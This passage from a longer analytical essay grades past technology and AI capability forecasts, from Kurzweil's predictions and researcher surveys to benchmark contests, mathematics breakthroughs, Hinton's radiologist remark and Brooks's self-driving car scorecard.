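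The grade for the translating telephone, which Kurzweil had also said would be in common use, depended on the same word. He conceded that none was on sale in June 2009, but pointed to several smartphone apps that had appeared by December, one of which soon topped the iPhone chart in Japan. Rennie did not think a few new apps amounted to common use. Luu, grading a version of the prediction with a date in the early 2000s, marked it wrong and said the technology was basically hopeless even in 2010. Armstrong partly addressed this problem by instructing his volunteers to ask what someone in 1999 would have pictured on reading such a word. A reader in 1999 would probably have pictured people routinely using translating phones, not apps that were a few weeks old.

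Predictions with several parts cause a different problem. Kurzweil wrote that computers with high-resolution displays would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to a thin book. He rated this essentially correct, citing music players not much larger than a credit card and a computer worn on the wrist. Luu graded a shorter version of the prediction and marked it wrong, because it covered all four sizes and only the book-sized computers existed. Someone who graded each size separately would have given it one out of four.

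Armstrong's preliminary test shows how much the grader can matter. Before recruiting volunteers, he picked ten of Kurzweil's paragraphs at random and found five true to some extent. Another forum user graded the same ten and put the success rate at 10% to 20%. The other user thought they differed mainly because Armstrong accepted a paragraph as weakly true if most of it held up, whereas he wanted every part to be basically right.

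Splitting predictions into small parts adds trivial ones. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so a failed forecast about roads scored 50%. Luu thought Kurzweil's few successes on the Wikipedia list were mostly safe predictions like this, such as that the world economy would not collapse. A forecaster can also gain or lose many points from one trend by restating it for laptops, phones and supercomputers.

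Some graders had the facts wrong. The forum user who regraded Armstrong's ten paragraphs admitted he nearly marked one false because he didn't know the devices it described existed. Graders who don't follow technology closely will make this mistake more often than the opposite one, which lowers the forecaster's score. Kurzweil, who follows it closely and knows many of the inventors, is more likely to mistake a prototype for a product in wide use.

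The record also depends on how the grades are combined. Luu noticed that only 3 of the 105 statements about 2019 had an average grade that rounded to "true", although 12% of the individual grades were "true". He took the smaller number as the better measure. But averaging pulls grades towards the middle from both ends of the scale, so it also lowers the share that are plainly false, from 52% of the individual grades to 30% of the statements (32 of 105).

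### Is a few years late close enough?

Kurzweil's best argument for his lenient rule concerns a bet. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor put up $20,000 on whether a computer would pass a version of Turing's test by 2029. Kurzweil asks us to suppose that a computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would win the bet, but Kurzweil thinks his own picture of the future would be essentially correct, because he takes Kapor to have meant that a computer would need centuries to pass, if it ever did.

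This is a good argument when the reference forecast comes from a real sceptic. Counting from 1999, an arrival in 2033 would give Kurzweil, who named 2029, a timing ratio of 34/30, or about 1.13. A sceptic who had named 2100 would be 67 years too late, with a ratio of 34/101, or about 0.34. A bet on whether it would arrive by 2029 would still give the whole prize to the sceptic, whose forecast was further from the truth.

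The argument is much weaker for the predictions Kurzweil was grading. Few people in 1999 thought that computers would take centuries to become lighter and more portable, so he had few sceptics to prove wrong. When Armstrong, in his preliminary test, counted a prediction as correct although it had not come true by 2009, a reader objected that for something widely expected within ten years, "good timing is the only impressive part". An allowance of a few years is also more generous on a ten-year forecast than on a thirty-year one.

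Kurzweil's reason for studying trends also counts against him. He says he began because most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted his projects to suit the world that would exist when he finished them. Rennie points out that anyone who took the book literally and built a business on self-driving cars or widespread speech translation by 2009 could have been in trouble. A three-year delay could have bankrupted a business that would otherwise have made a profit.

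A lenient rule can also reward luck. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most contact between teachers and students would be remote. That was false in 2019 but true for a while in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools. A grader who allows an extra year would have to credit the prediction, even though the change was caused by a virus rather than by the steady progress in computing that Kurzweil relied on. Armstrong sensibly told his graders to ignore the pandemic, but this meant deciding in advance which causes could count.

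The main weakness of "essentially correct" is that Kurzweil set its limits after he knew the results. Armstrong's two-year margin was also generous, but he fixed it before his volunteers started work, so they could not stretch it for a favourite prediction. Kurzweil's "few years" covered a supercomputer due in 2012, and it is unclear whether it would have covered one due in 2015. In work with political experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has tested the more general defence that a forecaster was only wrong about the timing.

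### What half credit does to a score

By its 2026 edition, the State of AI Report had graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. It gives half credit for some near misses but normally none for lateness. Its success rate is 48% if only hits count, 57% if a partial counts as half a hit, and 67% if partials count as full successes, which is how Kurzweil counted his "essentially correct" predictions.

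The choice matters more in individual years, where it can affect whether the forecasters seem to have had a bad year. Forecasts made in 2024 produced five hits, two partials and three misses, and those made in 2025 produced two hits, five partials and three misses. The success rate fell from 50% to 20% if only hits count, and from 60% to 45% if partials get half credit. If partials get full credit, it was 70% in both years.

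The report says its misses have errors of timing in common, more than errors of direction. It mentions two forecasts that came true after their deadlines, one from 2018 of a chip trade war and one from 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. Half credit for both would raise the overall score only from 57% to 59%. The report still defends its strict rule, arguing that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast".

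They haven't always kept to it. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the full scorecard, with a short reason for each verdict. In 2024 the authors marked the $1 billion forecast as a miss, noting that they would give it another year. The same year they gave a partial to a forecast that a generative AI media company would face an investigation over misuse during the US election campaign. That hadn't happened either, but they noted that there was still time.

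Another verdict looks generous about model size. In 2021 the authors predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best existing accuracy, 90.88% on a standard test, with a tenth as many parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The model they cited as proof scored 89.53% and had about a fifth as many. They graded the forecast a hit, although their definition of a partial includes forecasts that approached a threshold but did not cross it. Regrading it would barely change the total, since each of the 69 forecasts is worth about 1.4 points, but several such decisions in the same direction would add up.

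The forecasters admit that they grade themselves and advise readers to treat the partial grades with suspicion. Independent graders would remove the temptation to be generous, but they would not make the scores agree. Armstrong's two groups had no stake in Kurzweil's reputation and worked from nearly the same instructions, yet their scores differed by 12 points.

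## Have forecasts of AI capabilities since 2016 been too fast or too slow?

Forecasts of AI capabilities since 2016 have mostly been too slow, whereas the field's pioneers expected machines to do things decades before they could. The largest errors since 2016 have been in mathematics and on hard tests, where progress came years or even decades before forecasters expected it. They were too optimistic about robots and some games.

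Graders have less room to disagree about these forecasts than about Kurzweil's, because most of these give a median year, a probability, or a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark forecast usually predicts the score on a set date. If the actual score on that date is higher, some system passed the predicted score earlier, so the forecast was too slow.

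### Asking researchers for dates

In 2016 Katja Grace surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them, about a fifth, replied. She asked when there would be a 50% chance that AI had reached each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel.

The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), graded the answers seven years later and concluded that the researchers had got it "just right". They had expected AI to write a high-school history essay in 2023 and to win at top-level poker in 2019, and both happened on time. Of their misses, six forecasts were too fast and six were too slow. The only milestone outside the range they were 90% sure of was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which AI had not yet done.

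By Alexander's own figures, the researchers were too optimistic about the milestones that had come due when he graded them in 2023. Of the eleven with median dates of 2023 or earlier, none came early, two came in the expected year, three came up to a year late, and six had not come at all. The six milestones that did come early all had a median of 2026, so in 2023 they could count as early but not yet as late. Armstrong and Sotala's study has the same censoring problem.

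Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, reviewed the same survey in 2023 and found that AI had progressed more slowly than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming.

The researchers' answers about mathematics now look worst. Their median date for AI proving new theorems of the kind that top mathematics journals publish was 2066, the latest for any task. The next latest was 2051, for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans much sooner, by the middle of 2021. AI systems were proving theorems good enough for top journals by 2026 at the latest, so the median was at least 40 years too late, with a timing ratio of at most 10/50, or 0.2. The Putnam is easier than research, so 2051 was almost certainly far too late as well.

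Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions, and 740 researchers answered. Alexander found that nine milestones had come sooner than the new medians and none on time or late. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were too slow, because the earliest new median was 2024 and any milestone reached before then would count as early. Eight of the nine are much stronger evidence, because the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

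AI had already met some of the nine milestones when the researchers answered. An AI beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but in 2022 the median respondent expected that to happen in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. That wouldn't explain their forecasts for five more milestones, which they expected to be between four and ten years away. ChatGPT met those when it came out about three months after the survey.

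Alexander suggests that many respondents were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of estimating a date. If people always say "about six years" for a moderately hard task, and it happens in 2023, those asked in 2016 will look prescient and those asked in 2022 will look foolish. The data partly fit this explanation. It predicts that milestone dates would move six years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart, and the typical date moved three years later.

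Forecasts of human-level AI depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2016 the median was 2061 when Grace asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 when she asked about automating every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a later round with 2,778 researchers. Sarma and colleagues note that the median for the first wording moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Nobody can check those dates yet, but a median that moves 13 years in one year doesn't reflect a firm belief about timing.

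### Forecasting test scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked sooner. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, and forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score that any system would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. Of the four benchmarks, the two that became best known are MATH, which contains problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level.

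Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that forecasters underestimated progress on both the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they started. They predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of their distributions. They had not expected MATH to pass 50% until June 2025, a wait of just under four years, but it did so three years earlier. The ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait was about 0.2.

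Luck made the MATH error look bigger than it might have. Google's Minerva model set the record on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the Minerva paper had come out a day later, the same forecast would have looked too high instead of too low. Grading a forecast against the score on a single day can exaggerate a small difference in timing.

Steinhardt considered whether he had hired poor forecasters. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which could have made them look overconfident. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, to forecast MATH without that limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Steinhardt himself had expected even less progress, and in 2021 he was surprised that anyone would predict more than 50% by 2025. When his research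 group first released the dataset, someone told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond existing systems.

On the other two benchmarks, video recognition improved somewhat faster than the forecasters expected, and recognition of images altered to fool the system improved somewhat more slowly.

A year later the forecasts were much better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023. According to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters got MATH about right but again missed badly on MMLU. Steinhardt had also written down his reasons in advance, and they included most of the sources of improvement, but he forgot that bigger models would also train on more data.

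Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting general questions about world events. According to Hadshar, writing with the institute, the tournament ran in four stages over four months and rewarded forecasters for being accurate and for giving persuasive reasons.

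By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. QuALITY is a reading-comprehension benchmark, and the olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
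|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters gave these outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%. All four outcomes depended on language models improving, so a forecaster who was wrong about language models would probably miss all four. Still, the results support Steinhardt's ranking of the 2022 forecasts, which put the tournament's experts ahead of its superforecasters. The superforecasters did worse partly because they had missed recent news. At the first stage, around the time Minerva appeared, they were 95% sure that scores on MATH would still be below 55% in 2024.

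The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasts beat a rule that extended the current trend.

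Open Philanthropy (2023) found a similar split in 69 resolved Metaculus questions about AI. The forecasts showed no overall bias in either direction, but the crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Some of those measures are only weakly related to AI, because much of the computing power belonged to supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

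The 2022 tournament's forecasts of spending on AI training, by contrast, were too low. Planned Obsolescence points out that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. The State of AI Report's scorecard already counts a run costing more than $1 billion.

### How close were forecasts for 2025 and 2026?

Around the start of 2025, a group called AI Digest asked its newsletter readers and X followers to make AI forecasts for that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses. The respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

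| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
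| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The RE-Bench and FrontierMath medians were almost exactly right, although the RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven problems. On Cybench the median was 20 points too low. Epoch AI attributes this to respondents who ignored the trend because the problems looked hard, and to others who thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. On SWE-bench Verified the median was seven points too high, so respondents expected progress sooner than it came. They had argued, reasonably, that companies were training their models to do well on that test.

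The median FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because two errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered after.

Respondents could also state a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The range contained the answer 76.5% of the time on FrontierMath, close to the ideal 80%, but only 57.7% of the time on revenue. The revenue figure AI Digest supplied was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, growth at the upper end of what respondents expected would have produced about $19 billion. Revenue had actually grown by a factor of 4.8 in a year.

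A more select group did worse over a shorter period. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in the industry, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes forecasts that panellists made in late 2025 of scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

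That is a five-year error on a five-year forecast, but the test had only 15 problems, so the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems. One reader of the institute's report pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three of the 15, and that GPT-5.2 raised the total only to five.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The best system at the time managed 1.5 hours at 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result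 of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The most complete review of recent forecasts is by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the panel. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and by his reckoning only slightly. Anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

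That means the leaders had timing ratios between 1 and 3, with delays of a year at most.

Todd is also frank about his own record. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of falling for company hype. He now judges that about three of the article's figures for the end of 2026 were on track and three or four were too slow. In August 2025 he began making formal forecasts for LEAP:

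- **FrontierMath.** He forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- **LiveCodeBench Pro.** He forecast 23% for the end of 2026. He puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, higher than the institute's figure for GPT-5.2.
- **METR's time horizon.** He forecast 6 hours at 80% success for the end of 2026, with a range of about 5 to 9, and thinks this is on track.
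- **Work with AI help.** He forecast that AI would assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027. The share at the end of 2025 was 5.7%, when most people had expected 4%.
- **Revenue.** His median for the leading AI companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, which he thinks may prove too high.

Three of Todd's five forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two were much too slow. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both. His FrontierMath forecast was lower than the 40% that respondents to the AI Digest survey had expected by the end of 2025. This is odd, because he was writing at least seven months later and forecasting a year further ahead.

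Other people's revenue forecasts were too low as well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd rates *AI 2027* as one of the most accurate forecasts because events have moved at 70–90% of its pace, but it also underestimated revenue. It predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on jobs or economic growth by now.

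Todd graded himself and chose which forecasts to discuss, but he reports a bad record, so vanity isn't an obvious source of bias. A bigger limitation is that all of these exercises ended during the same run of fast progress, so they can't show how the same people would do if progress slowed.

### Mathematics

The largest error concerns famous open problems. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median answer was that AI would not solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

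It took less than two years. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had helped it solve the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Harrison Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026). On 6 October the company released solutions to hundreds of other open problems. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Two organisations that develop the checking software and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

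The survey's median was therefore about 28 years too late, with a timing ratio of 2/30, or 0.07. The researchers of 2024 overestimated the time needed by a factor of about 15, while Simon's theorem prediction, even on the strictest reading, underestimated it by a factor of about 7.

The question in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) also counted substantial help from AI, so the result would count even if a strict grader objected that Alpöge guided the search and Claude contributed a crucial suggestion late on. The median expert gave a 60% chance that this would happen by 2040, while a quarter gave 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less. For 2027 the median was only 10%, and Todd's figure was 7%. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this outcome alone doesn't show that the panel was wrong. It counts against them more heavily because so many other unlikely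 results were in the same direction.

Forecasters were slow to respond even after the first proofs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the Riemann result, forecasters still expected it in 2035. By then AI had been solving very hard problems for six months. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) dates the change to about the middle of May.

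Mathematicians were also surprised. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of one of the October results as "complete science fiction". Aaronson recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved a Millennium problem. He complains that people now react to each such event by naming a harder one. If they do, nobody can grade their forecasts, because the event they were waiting for keeps changing.

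The table gives the dated forecasts from these exercises.

| Forecast | Date made | Date forecast | Date of event | Timing error | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: beat the best at Angry Birds | 2016 | 2020 | After 2022 | 3 years or more (too early) | 1.75 or more |
| Survey: high-school history essay | 2016 | 2023 | 2023 | None | 1.0 |
| Survey: theorems for top journals | 2016 | 2066 | 2026 | 40 years (too late) | 0.2 |
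| Survey: theorems for top journals | 2022 | 2037 | 2026 | 11 years (too late) | 0.3 |
| Hypermind: 50% on MATH | 2021 | 2025 | 2022 | 3 years (too late) | 0.2 |
| Survey: famous open problem | 2024 | 2054 | 2026 | 28 years (too late) | 0.07 |
| LEAP: 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) | 2025 | 2030 | Within weeks | About 5 years (too late) | Near 0 |

### Why were the errors mostly too late?

One of the two reasons Todd gives for his mistakes is that he had not fully appreciated that progress on many benchmarks is roughly exponential at first, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it reaches 4% after six months and 32% after two years. Someone who expects it to keep gaining two points every six months will forecast only 10% for that date.

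Todd's other reason is that he expected a slowdown. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the new pace would last. He often forecast a number halfway between the old and new trends. This was a sensible hedge, but the faster trend continued. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts have been more accurate since.

Linear extrapolation can't be the whole explanation. Many of the AI Digest respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, and their forecasts were still far too low. The researchers of December 2024 had no score to extrapolate when they chose 2054, a date thirty years away. According to an old joke that Alexander repeats, every forecast of transformative AI is about thirty years out, which is near enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to it.

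Old information also lowered forecasts. In 2022, researchers predicted future dates for milestones that AI had already reached, and the AI Digest respondents started from a revenue figure that was months out of date. When a quantity doubles in a few months, much of a forecaster's error comes from starting with the last number they remember.

The choice of benchmark also affects whether forecasts turn out too fast or too slow. Researchers tend to build new tests from problems that current systems fail, so scores start near zero and have a lot of room to rise. The forecasts also concern the best score by any system, which cannot fall. And benchmark problems usually have answers that a computer can check, which makes them easier to train on. Yudkowsky similarly expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. Tasks such as laundry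 don't have answers that a computer can check, which may be part of the reason that forecasts about robots were too fast.

A list of forecasts mostly about mathematics and programming benchmarks will therefore make forecasters look more pessimistic about AI progress than a list that includes robots, research papers and public opinion. Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI is well supported for test scores, revenue and mathematics, but less so for AI in general.

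### Who came close, and did a short horizon help?

The forecasters who came closest were Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd for 2023, the AI Digest respondents on two of their five benchmarks, and, if the trend holds, Todd on METR's time horizon. All of them were forecasting less than a year and a half ahead. On mathematics, Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted the advance in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

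Small errors are easier over short horizons, partly because an event can't happen before the forecast is made. Whatever the forecaster's skill, a forecast for next year can be at most a year too late, while a forecast made in 2016 for 2066 can be fifty years too late. The one-year forecasts are less impressive when judged by timing ratio. The Hypermind forecast for MATH and the 2016 forecast for theorems both have ratios of about 0.2, although the first was off by three years and the second by forty.

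A short horizon didn't guarantee accuracy. The MATH forecast missed by 38 points in under a year, and Open Philanthropy found no clear difference in accuracy between Metaculus questions that closed less than a year before resolution and those that closed about two years before. Steinhardt and the AI Digest respondents may have benefited more from forecasting just after a surprise, when it was easier to believe that scores could jump. Steinhardt forecast weeks after Minerva, and many of the respondents forecast soon after o3.

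Steinhardt also left room for being wrong, and most people don't. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked his readers a set of questions about AI and had them give ranges they were 90% sure contained the answers. Readers could make their ranges as wide as they liked, even 0 to 100, but on a question about how AI would rank in programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half of them could be right.

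## Did AI change work and transport when forecasters said it would?

AI has mostly changed hospitals, roads and offices later than forecasters expected, or in a different way. Since 2016, it has improved at tests and mathematics sooner than forecasters expected. Three well-known cases help explain the difference: Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists, car companies' promises of driverless cars, and Dario Amodei's March 2025 forecast about computer code.

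Three steps lie between a machine that can do a task and a change in how people work or travel. Someone has to turn the ability into a product that customers can legally use, and the product has to spread from a few customers to most of them. Wide use then has to affect jobs or output, which may take years or never happen. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that research, hype, deployment and economic change each move at their own pace, and that many forecasters assume one pace for all of them. A forecast with a single date covers all three steps, so its timing error doesn't show which step the forecaster misjudged.

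### "Stop training radiologists"

Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic also quotes his next words, which are usually left out: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." So his forecast was for 2021, or 2026 at the latest.

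The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected. He separates Hinton's prediction from Hinton's advice, and the two need different evidence. The prediction was about how well software would read images. The advice would be good only if hospitals also needed fewer radiologists for decades, because a student who began a five-year residency in 2016 would qualify around 2021 and work until about 2050.

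So far hospitals have needed more radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over ten years. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Radiologists' average salary was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, which uses AI tools heavily, employed 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

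Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area alongside Hinton's remark. That shortage doesn't count against Hinton, because technologists operate the scanners and he made no forecast about them.

The software has improved a great deal, though mostly one task at a time. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 1,000 AI applications for medicine, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to The New York Times' *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025). Charles Kahn, a professor of radiology, told the paper that the tools "for the most part look for one thing", such as a lump in the breast. A Mayo Clinic radiologist who helped develop one tool said it saved her 15 to 30 minutes on every kidney image, according to The Star's reprint of the article,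 *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

Wu's *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026) describes newer software that also measures tumours, moves urgent scans up the queue and sometimes drafts a preliminary interpretation. In September 2026 a Chinese news report, Sina's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), announced the world's first expert-level general imaging AI, under a headline beginning "Hinton was wrong!" Such headlines tend to exaggerate, and matching an expert is still less than Hinton predicted. He did not limit his forecast to particular findings, and for reading images in general it was at least five years too early. Its timing ratio is 2 or more against his five years, and about 1 or more against his ten. A grader who accepts single findings, such as one kind of lump, might say that AI met the forecast years ago.

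Several things have kept radiologists in work. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be responsible for a diagnosis that software missed. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. AI has made scans cheaper and faster to produce, so doctors order more of them, and radiologists have used the time software saves on each scan to read more scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

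According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that his remark had been too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong on timing but not direction. He now expects AI and radiologists together to do most image interpretation. The Decoder, an AI news site, quotes him as saying that AI makes radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

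In 2016 Hinton predicted that software would outperform radiologists, and in 2025 he predicted that radiologists would work with it. The second forecast changes the event as well as the date, so it could come true in every hospital while the first stayed false. It also doesn't support his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, since a hospital with very efficient radiologists can still want more of them.

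### A car that drives itself

In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a fully autonomous car in commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Executives at other companies made similar promises. Rodney Brooks has tracked twenty promises that executives had made by 2017, eighteen of them due by the end of 2025. By his count, none has come true, even late.

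Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Brooks (2022) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he was reacting to hype that had led people to expect, among other things, that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. Most of his predictions give a year before which something will not happen.

| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
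|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city that can pick up and drop off anywhere in its area | 2032 | Waymo had one in San Francisco by 2024, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo operates in 15 cities |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 | No city has done so |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |

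Brooks's "no earlier than" forecasts fail only if the event comes too soon. His forecast for electric cars therefore counts as fully correct, although he now calls the date "probably wildly optimistic". He also thinks his dates for people on Mars were far too early, yet expects to check them off in the 2030s as "having been not wrong". A forecaster who gave a very distant year for everything would seldom be wrong, just as someone who always forecast "no tornado" would usually be right.

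Brooks did take risks, however, because executives were promising the same things within a few years. He also gave some predictions a latest date, such as that researchers would agree on AI's next big thing between 2023 and 2027. Large language models arrived in 2023. He admits he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the year.

Brooks's clearest miss was in San Francisco. In January 2025 he conceded that Alphabet's Waymo had a service there that looked and felt like the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. It arrived about six years after his forecast instead of at least fourteen, a timing ratio of 0.43 or less. Instead of marking the prediction wrong, he added a grade called "hemming and hawing" for events that look like the forecast one but fall short of what companies had promised.

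Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, objects that people still help self-driving cars. He describes staff who answer passengers' calls, staff who send commands to confused cars, and gig workers who close doors that passengers left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights and sent requests for a human to confirm what to do. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars blocked intersections.

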